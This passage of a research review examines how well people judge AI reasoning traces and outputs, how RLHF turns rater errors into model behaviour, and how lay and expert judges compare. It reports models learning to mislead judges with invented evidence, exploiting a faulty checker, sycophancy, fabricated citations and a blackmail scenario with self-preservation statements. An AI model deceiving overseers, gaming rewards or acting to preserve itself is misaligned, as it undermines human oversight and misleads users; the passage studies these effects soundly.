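In the first two cases, people chose a sentence with an obvious logical connection to the target. The sheep calculation needs the fact that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but deleting the sentence that states this made no difference because the question and another sentence in the trace also state it. The third case is harder to explain. When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the start of the trace, the model began to state the total cost instead of questioning its answer.

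People can also disagree about which steps matter, as the students in Lim and colleagues' study did. Even if they agreed, they could still be wrong, because Levy and colleagues' results show that readers can share the same mistaken idea of how a model uses its text.

### What a deletion measures

The sentence-removal test measures a narrow kind of influence, which is whether deleting one sentence changes the wording of another when everything else stays in place. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting just one may have no effect, even if deleting both would. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noted a similar problem with tests that erase parts of a model's input. Those tests assume that each part contributes independently, which is often untrue.

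The test also can't distinguish a strong influence from a weak one. Suppose a model gives one continuation a probability of 51% and another 49%. A deletion that reverses these figures changes the whole sentence, so it counts as dependence. A deletion that lowers a continuation's probability from 99% to 60% has a much larger effect, but it doesn't count because the model still writes the same sentence.

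Some of the changes also make little difference to the reasoning. In one problem, the model has to find 25% of 16, and the target divides 16 by 4. When the researchers deleted the sentence announcing the calculation, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which is equivalent.

Participants may also have understood the task differently. The instructions asked for the step that was "crucial for the target step", then explained that its absence would significantly change what the AI wrote. Someone who focused on the word "crucial" might have looked for the sentence that best supported the target. That is a reasonable way to follow an argument, but it doesn't predict well what happens when a sentence like "Okay, let's see" is deleted.

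The study's results count against using people's reading of a trace as evidence of what caused each step. They don't show that people are bad at judging whether reasoning is sound, because the study didn't ask participants to look for errors. A person could check every calculation in the sheep problem correctly and still choose the wrong sentence.

### Influence on the final answer

For many purposes, a step's effect on the answer matters more than its effect on the next sentence. Most single steps seem to have little effect on the answer. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), more than 90% of steps in four models' solutions to MATH-500 problems could be deleted without changing the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes similar results to redundancy, since a model can recover the right answer from the remaining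 steps.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence without deleting anything. They stopped a trace after each step and had the model finish it 50 times. The influence of step *t* is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer:

$$A_t = P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\ldots,t) - P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\ldots,t-1)$$

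In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup. That step had no effect on this probability. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. The two steps look much alike, and a reader who hadn't worked through the geometry would have little reason to pick the second as the one that mattered.

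Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could identify the influential steps by reading the trace. Of the later tests, this is the closest to Levy and colleagues' experiment, though it had no human judges. The best model without special training scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed on one set of problems, and a sixth on another.

The researchers also trained models for the task, and these did better when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, 55% to 60% of the steps that the models ranked in the top 0.5% for influence were influential, compared with 8% to 16% when the final answer was right. Some of the success on wrong answers may have come from an easy clue, because the influential step in those traces was often the one that stated the answer.

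These results suggest that the difficulty lies partly in the text, not only in human readers. But if a model would almost always work out a missing step for itself, that step has no influence by this measure, even if the answer logically depends on it. This happens most on easy problems, and Du and colleagues found fewer influential steps in GSM8K traces than in traces for harder contest problems. Levy and colleagues used only GSM8K, so many of the sentences their participants studied may have had little effect on the answer.

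*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be cautious about single deletions. Models often restate a deleted idea later in the trace, so deleting it may seem to have no effect. The researchers therefore regenerated the rest of the trace repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. They also found that inserting sentences the model would not have written had small and unstable effects. A trace with a missing sentence may be similarly unnatural.

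They applied their method to four models in a fictional scenario in which the models sometimes blackmailed someone. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" from the traces hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, although many readers would probably take such statements as the motive. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A plausible motive stated in a trace may therefore have little to do with the decision.

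### Useful explanations that may not be faithful

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the human test, suggests why readers might misunderstand traces. It describes someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. This person would write down whatever helped them continue, perhaps in a private code, and leave out much of the work. A model is in a similar position because the text is all it carries forward from one word to the next. The model can therefore need the text to reach its answer even if the text doesn't explain how it got there.

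The analogy shows that this is possible, but not how common it is. In Du and colleagues' geometry problem, the ordinary meaning of the sentence about point A explains well why the answer became more likely. Traces may be easier to interpret where a model finds its own mistake than where it repeats facts from the question.

People may also learn something useful from an explanation without knowing which steps mattered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. For instance, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately when they could read its explanation. Because they first made predictions without explanations,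 practice may account for some of the improvement.

This task avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's main objection to human judgment, because researchers can check people's predictions against the model's answers. But correct predictions don't show that an explanation is faithful. When Hong and Roth gave the same task to language models, explanations written after the answer helped the models slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it. If GPT-4 writes that a cheetah runs at 70 miles an hour, a reader can use that figure to predict GPT-4's answer about the sports car, even if the figure played no part in its first answer.

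## Training a model on human approval

RLHF trains a model on people's ratings, so a judge's mistake can change how the model writes. In most of the experiments described so far, a mistake affected a research result or a decision about one answer.

### From ratings to rewards

RLHF usually starts with people choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. People are too slow to rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, fits the scores so that

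$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's score will be about 1 point higher than B's. If they are evenly split, the scores will be equal.

The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which the new probability of an answer *y* is

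$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's original probability, and β is larger when the developer trains harder for reward.

Training can therefore exaggerate raters' preferences. Suppose that, before training, a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief half the time and corrects it half the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time, that answer scores about 1 point more than the correction. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 73% of the time. With β = 3, it agrees 95% of the time, although raters preferred the correction 27% of the time.

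### Random and shared errors

Suppose raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, but accidentally record the opposite choice in a fifth of comparisons. They will then record a preference for the right answer 74% of the time. In a small dataset, these slips could give some wrong answers the higher score. Over many comparisons, they largely average out and the right answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from about 2.2 points to 1.0.

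More labels don't help if raters make the same mistake. If most of them prefer a wrong answer because it includes an invented statistic, the reward model will learn to score invented statistics highly, and extra labels from similar raters will reinforce the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about biases among raters who work under similar conditions.

Experiments support the first half of this account. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels chose the better answer 84.3% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. Replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered this to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%.

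Random errors can still weaken a reward model while barely changing its accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some comparisons. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. But wrong labels also shrank the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller of two reward models, and about 33% for the larger. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the clearest difference. Human errors probably cluster on close comparisons, though people wouldn't get every one of them wrong.

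Asking raters to justify their choices may not reveal these errors. Wu also had 50 Prolific participants choose between chatbot answers and explain why. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised the answer they had turned down. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, which made the swaps harder to spot.

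Training with automatic checkers shows more clearly what happens when a model can exploit an error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such training. In one, reversing the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions lowered a model's accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Models did not exploit a similar fault that worked only half the time. Human judges are less predictable than a keyword check, so a trick has to work on them fairly often before training will reinforce it.

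### Two ways to gain approval

Making wrong answers more convincing can be an attractive way to raise approval. To see why, suppose half of a model's answers are right, and judges accept 75% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones. They then approve 58% of all answers. The table compares two changes that would each raise approval to about 70%. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall approval |
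|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 75% | 41% | 58% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| More answers are right | 85% | 75% | 41% | 70% |

If *a* is the share of answers that are right, approval before training is

$$0.75a + 0.41(1-a) = 0.41 + 0.34a$$

Each extra point of accuracy therefore adds only about a third of a point of approval, so the model needs about 35 more points of accuracy to gain 12 points of approval. Once judges accept 65% of wrong answers, an extra point of accuracy adds only a tenth of a point, so training rewards correct answers even less. A model could even gain approval while becoming less accurate. If its accuracy fell to 40% while judges accepted 65% of its wrong answers, approval would still be 69%.

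The calculation doesn't show which change training will produce, because that depends on which one the model can learn more easily and whether it has the information it needs to be right. Process supervision, which rewards individual steps, leaves the same incentive in place if judges accept bad steps.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. People judged answers from models before and after training, using 250 questions for each of two tasks.

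In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right.

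In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program written by the model was correct. They could write and run their own tests. Both groups differed from an ordinary crowd because the researchers had dropped 10 of the 45 freelancers and 10 of the 20 students they first hired, mostly for inaccurate or careless work, and paid more for correct verdicts. Judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

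For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other on users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

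| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the false positive rate by 24.1 points on reading questions with the first reward model, and by 18.3 points on programming. The models' accuracy hardly improved. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

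Judges used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version, so they did not become less careful.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. Some switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic figures, and a judge agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The programming model's wrong programs were also harder to read after training, and some passed every test a student tried.

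The researchers also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and judges' false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, judges often said they were unsure, because the reward had not trained the models to argue persuasively. This supports the claim that the flawed reward, rather than extra training itself, made the wrong answers convincing.

### The re-examination

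Other researchers have cited the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for instance, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of what a flawed reward can do. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was much less ordinary than the original paper suggests.

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study, and reproduced the fall in accuracy on the reading task using the original code. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, for about 98% of answers. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. When they used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it classified about 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer having a clear answer in the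 text.

The reward model had even less information. It was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could not check whether a quotation was real or an answer was right. The model being trained therefore had little chance of finding the right answer and no reliable reward for doing so, but a more persuasive argument could still raise its score. In the illustrative calculation, these conditions would leave the model almost no way to gain approval through accuracy.

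Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both models and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

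To find out how much the stories mattered, the researchers repeated the training with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the choice of model or instructions. The researchers did not test which.

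They found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students. They thought these limits were unlikely to explain most of the programming result but did not retrain that model. They also did not test the other reading reward model with their fixes.

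Most importantly, they did not repeat the human study. The model can learn to give more right answers when it has the story, but their result doesn't show whether its remaining wrong answers are more or less convincing to people than before.

Higher accuracy could still leave people better off. Suppose judges accept 75% of right answers, as in the illustrative calculation, and training raises their acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 65%. If the model's accuracy stays at 50%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 35% to 46%. If accuracy also rises to 72%, that share falls to 25%, even though judges catch fewer of the wrong answers they see.

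### The authors' response

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to simulate supervision by people who don't have time to check a long text. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that widely used training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories have it. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

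Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices, so they suspect the choices were mistakes. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss what that implies.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. Hurried raters sometimes judge an argument without checking its source, although the study's own judges could read the passage. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a story would normally give it the full story. The experiment is therefore good evidence about training in which the model usually can't find the right answer and the rater can't check it.

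The human measurements are still valid. Judges who had the passage or could run the program accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the original ones. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the setup inflated the effect. No one has yet repeated the human study with their fixes to measure how large the effect is.

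### Approval from users

One of the clearest commercial examples involved ratings from users instead of paid raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company released it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal. The problem was flattery rather than bad reasoning, but the case shows that a preference users share can affect a commercial model.

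People may also approve of an answer before they can tell how good it is. In *RLHS* (2025), 200 Prolific participants used AI assistants in a simulated marketplace. At first, they were about as satisfied with a model trained by ordinary RLHF as with one trained on feedback that took later outcomes into account. Their satisfaction with the RLHF model fell significantly once they saw the outcome.

### Newer evidence

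Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models score replies that agree with a user's mistake higher than replies that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and used a language model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new replies to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of replies grew. On the other questions it became less common, so optimising for reward does not always make a model more misleading. The study did not trace the scores to individual raters' mistakes.

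Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models almost entirely for changing a listener's mind. The models played prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and another language model played the juror. With an initially sceptical juror, training raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor had a list of the evidence, so missing text can't explain the fabrications as easily as it could in the reading experiment.

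However, the prosecutor always had to argue for conviction, and this reward did not depend on the truth, whereas human raters at least sometimes reward correctness. Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so fabrication was not the only way to succeed. The models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than deception.

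Invented sources are a related problem because they impress readers who don't look them up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked 12 openly available models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Models that had only learned to predict text fabricated citations 4.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for models with further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication only in the further-trained models. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations scored these models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more sources.

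Naboulsi's conclusion about whether rewards caused the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". The further training included imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, and a model may invent sources simply because it has learned to follow instructions. Proof would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards. Wen and colleagues compared their flawed rewards with a reward for correct answers in this way, but the shortened stories make that comparison hard to apply to ordinary training.

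## Lay judges and experts on the same material

If crowdworkers miss flaws because they lack expertise, developers could hire experts instead. Researchers can test whether that would help by giving both groups the same material and comparing their verdicts.

### Emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 US adults on Prolific to look for the same nine behaviours in GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The annotators and the Prolific participants had nearly the same instructions. The behaviours form three groups: soothing, reframing and endorsing. If a woman writes that her friend hasn't answered a message and must hate her, a reply could soothe her by saying that this sounds painful, reframe the situation by suggesting that the friend may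 be busy, or endorse her view by agreeing that the friend hates her.

Spotting that a reply endorses the woman's view is relevant to detecting bad reasoning, because her evidence hardly supports that view. It is not the same as finding an error, since she may still be right.

About three lay people rated each reply. The table compares their majority verdicts with the experts' verdicts in cases where both experts agreed. The last two columns give weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones.

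| Behaviour | Lay detection rate | Lay false-alarm rate | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between average lay and average expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Lay majorities missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. The false-alarm rates suggest that the lay panels were more reluctant to report endorsement than the other two behaviours. Chi and colleagues conclude instead that lay people find endorsement particularly hard to identify, but for all three behaviours the detection rate is 45 to 47 points above the false-alarm rate, so the panels were about equally good at telling each behaviour from its absence.

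Individual lay raters were inconsistent, especially about endorsing. Their reliability, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing.

The experts also agreed least about endorsement. Average lay ratings matched average expert ratings about as well as the two experts matched each other, although averaging removes some of the noise that lowers agreement between individuals. The detection rates exclude the cases on which the experts disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

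GPT-5.6 wrote some replies in the role of a friend and others in the role of a therapist. Two language models coded about 9,000 replies and found more endorsement and less reframing in the friend replies. But lay people rated the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A developer who trained a model on helpfulness ratings would therefore get little warning that the model had started to agree with users more.

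### Empathy between people

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with three communication experts on 200 conversations in which one person tried to support someone with a problem. Both groups rated 21 components of empathy, such as whether the supporter asked questions or dismissed the other person's feelings. None of the components concerned the logical validity of what anyone said.

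The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, but only 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but its table supports 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 components. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. Four crowdworkers each described the reply differently, and only one called it dismissive.

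When the question is whether someone felt understood, that person's own rating seems a better gold label than an expert's. Some components asked how a reply would make the person with the problem feel, and those people had rated the replies themselves. On six of the nine components with such ratings, the crowd agreed with those ratings more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have rated generously, which would raise their agreement even if the crowd couldn't tell which replies had helped.

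Lay judgments may become less useful as models improve. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, summarises a study by Zixiu Wu, Simone Balloccu and colleagues in which therapists and lay people judged counselling "reflections", which restate what a client has said, for instance that she seems upset because someone invaded her privacy. Lay and expert ratings correlated at 0.74 for reflections by GPT-2 but at 0.44 for those by the more capable GPT-3.

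Reiter suggests that GPT-3's faults were subtler, or that its fluency misled lay people. But if nearly all of its reflections were acceptable, their quality would vary less, and the correlation between lay and expert judgments could fall even if lay people judged as well as before.

The same study found that both groups rated real therapists' reflections lower when they were mixed with GPT-3's reflections than with GPT-2's. The effect was stronger for lay people, so expertise may make judges less influenced by what else they have just read.

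### Medical answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers to questions from a medical forum, 30 each from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three models about equally well.

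However, the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated qualities such as logical consistency and medical accuracy, while lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on the answers were. The study therefore can't show whether lay people would have noticed differences in accuracy if asked. There may also have been few serious errors to notice, since physicians reported an invented fact in about one of their 450 ratings.

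ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Lay people placed more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate. Both patterns come from ten lay raters and 30 answers per model, so neither is strong evidence about lay readers in general.

An older experiment used worse answers. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded GPT-3's answers to patients' questions, and 96 lay people then judged whether a selection of them were valid, without knowing who had written each one.

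| Answer | Lay people who called it valid |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy according to physicians | 95% |
| GPT-3, low accuracy according to physicians | 87% |
| Written by a doctor | 81% |

If the low-accuracy answers count as flawed, lay people had a detection rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. They also said they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors' answers, which may be one reason they accepted more of GPT-3's.

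The gold labels may have been too harsh. An answer could be labeled low accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate, so some low-accuracy answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians who supplied the labels also knew that GPT-3 had written the answers. In a later comparison, three of them rated GPT-3's answers lower than doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know the source rated the two about the same. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but experts can evidently be influenced by more than an answer's content.

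### Ratings and comparisons

Two judges can agree on which answer is better even if they use the rating scale differently. If one rates a pair of answers 4 and 3 and the other rates them 3 and 2, they disagree on both ratings but agree that the first answer is better.

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, tested both methods on answers based on retrieved documents. People wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half. Workers on Prolific compared 1,352 pairs on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow or explained things in more detail. In a smaller test, workers rated 47 answers one at a time on four-point scales. Five workers judged each pair and each single answer.

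Agreement among workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 for comparisons and 0.21 for ratings after a correction that removed roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. Without the correction, alpha for comparisons was 0.19. The correction was likely to raise agreement because it estimates workers' competence largely from how well they agree with one another. Leaving out the fifth of pairs that were hardest to tell apart raised alpha further, to 0.48, still well below the customary minimum of 0.67.

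The study's three experts, who were among the researchers, compared 30 of the hardest pairs of answers. Their alpha was 0.03, compared with −0.07 for crowdworkers on all the hard pairs. The experts called pairs equal more often than the crowdworkers, who tended to pick a winner. The experts didn't rate single answers, so the study doesn't show whether experts would do this more consistently than crowds.

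Experienced specialists can disagree about comparisons too. For *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital specialists with at least ten years' experience compared 50 pairs of explanations of a medical model's output. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 for reasoning quality, 0.18 for practical usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness. The researchers attribute the disagreement to small differences in quality between the explanations. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people with technical degrees were no better than others at judging faithfulness.

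Higher agreement on comparisons may also be weak evidence about soundness. Gienapp and colleagues didn't ask workers to judge factual correctness, because that would have required checking each answer against its sources. Asking which answer was more correct wouldn't have shown whether both were wrong. Judges may agree perfectly that one of two invalid proofs is better, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to prefer that proof without learning that it is invalid.

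### How often experts are wrong

Experts agree much more closely when their field has clear standards of correctness. In *EngTrace* (2025), 15 engineering experts judged 300 solutions written by language models, with three experts per solution. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.781 on individual steps and 0.966 on final answers. When the experts rejudged some of the solutions, their verdicts on steps matched their earlier ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.828. The disagreement between experts may therefore come largely from each expert's own inconsistency.

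Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges grade more than 5,000 mathematical proofs by language models. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

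$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate could be higher, because two judges who both miss a subtle error will agree. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

These judges could consult official solutions where these existed, mark a verdict as uncertain and decline proofs they found too complex. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible problems from o4-mini, a language model. Experts without this help might make more mistakes.

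Experts seem to disagree more in medicine. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of experts scored 30 cases that other panels had already scored. The correlation between the old and new scores was 0.40 for the diagnosis and 0.31 for the reasoning behind it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, show how much work expert checking can take. They selected 319 multiple-choice medical questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Two clinicians independently answered each question and evaluated GPT-4's long explanation. They could search the internet, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, and most of the clinicians had trained in the UK, while the questions came from US exams.

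The researchers excluded those 97 questions and measured how well a single clinician judged the remaining explanations. The table compares this result with experts' accuracy on other material from the same project.

| Material | Judge | Correct items accepted | Flawed items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of difficult medical questions | One clinician | 92% | 44% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 92% | 90% |
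| Sentences in legal arguments | One legal expert | 96% | 82% |
| Python programs | Programmers | 99% | 98% |

A single clinician accepted more than half of the flawed explanations. The clinicians could read GPT-4's answer before choosing their own, so it may have influenced them. One clinician, who worked through all 319 questions, learned partway through that the model did poorly on this set, and then agreed with it less often and matched the official key more often (57.6% of the time, up from 45.6%). The warning made no measurable difference to the other clinicians.

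The higher figures for surgery and law are somewhat inflated because they exclude the roughly one in five sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed. Programmers had an advantage because they could test a program, and they were asked to give inputs on which it worked or failed.

Even programmers found it hard to agree on what was wrong with a written explanation that reached the right conclusion. Their account of the flaw matched the reference account in 60% of cases when the explanation misjudged whether a program worked, but in 26% when it gave the right verdict for bad reasons. Uesato and colleagues saw the same pattern in school mathematics, where annotators agreed much less about bad reasoning when the final answer was right.

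### Knowledge, training and time

Experts usually know more about a subject than crowdworkers, but they may also have more practice at judging, more time and better pay. It matters which of these makes the difference, because giving a crowdworker ten more minutes is much cheaper than hiring a physician. *HumanAgencyBench* examined disagreements between crowdworkers and a language model, and usually sided with the model. The paper suggests that the workers may have lacked either knowledge or time, but its data couldn't separate the two.

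Some judgments depend on knowledge. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), members of the public judged answers from health chatbots. They found accuracy difficult to assess, even when asked only for a general impression, but felt more confident about clarity and relevance. Palod and colleagues' participants likewise judged exam answers shown without explanations most accurately when they said they already knew the solution.

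*FindTheFlaws* could be used for a stricter test of lay judges. Specialists checked or rewrote flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions, aiming for solutions that might deceive even a non-expert with internet access and a calculator. The researchers did not measure how often non-experts were deceived.

Subject knowledge alone doesn't prepare someone to check a language model's work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts evaluated a system that answered scholarly questions but tended not to check its citations. The researchers suggest that the experts didn't know how often models invent sources and had too little time to look up the citations. A short warning to the same experts might have solved the first problem.

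The evidence on training crowdworkers is mixed. In one of Kumar and colleagues' four datasets, the workers were freelancers with an hour's training. Kumar and colleagues say the training did not close the gap with experts, but the gap remained on only one of the three components.

| Component | Typical agreement between two experts | Agreement between trained workers and the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
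| Showing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Asking about the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Communicating understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The last column has a small advantage, because the median of three experts' ratings varies less than one expert's rating. The trained workers still agreed with experts more closely than most of the untrained workers did on the other datasets. But those datasets contained different conversations and questions, so training may not explain the difference.

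The time judges spend varies widely between studies. Gienapp and colleagues' workers took an average of about 100 seconds to read each pair of answers and respond to seven questions. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent about 17 times as long on each question and still missed many flaws. Extra time can't guarantee a reliable verdict, but nobody could check a long medical argument in 100 seconds. An experiment that randomly assigned both lay people and experts to short or long sessions, with or without training, could show how much expertise, time and training each contribute to reliability.

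### Specialists in AI development

Developers already use specialists for work that few crowdworkers could do. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a team developing models for the International Mathematical Olympiad had human experts grade 840 solutions by 14 publicly available models. The team also built an automatic grader and compared it with experts on 170 internal models. The automatic and expert grades correlated highly, but the automatic grader sometimes missed serious logical errors or marked down unusual but correct solutions. The team recommends using the automatic grader alongside human graders when the verdict on an individual proof matters.

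Companies that supply labelled data can also recruit specialists. Recchia and colleagues found their programmers through one such company, Surge AI, which provided two for each problem.

These projects don't show what share of developers' human feedback now comes from specialists. Researchers still use crowds, and evaluating model output was their most common use of crowdsourcing in Velutharambath and colleagues' 2026 survey. Commercial developers may have moved further towards specialists, or hardly at all.

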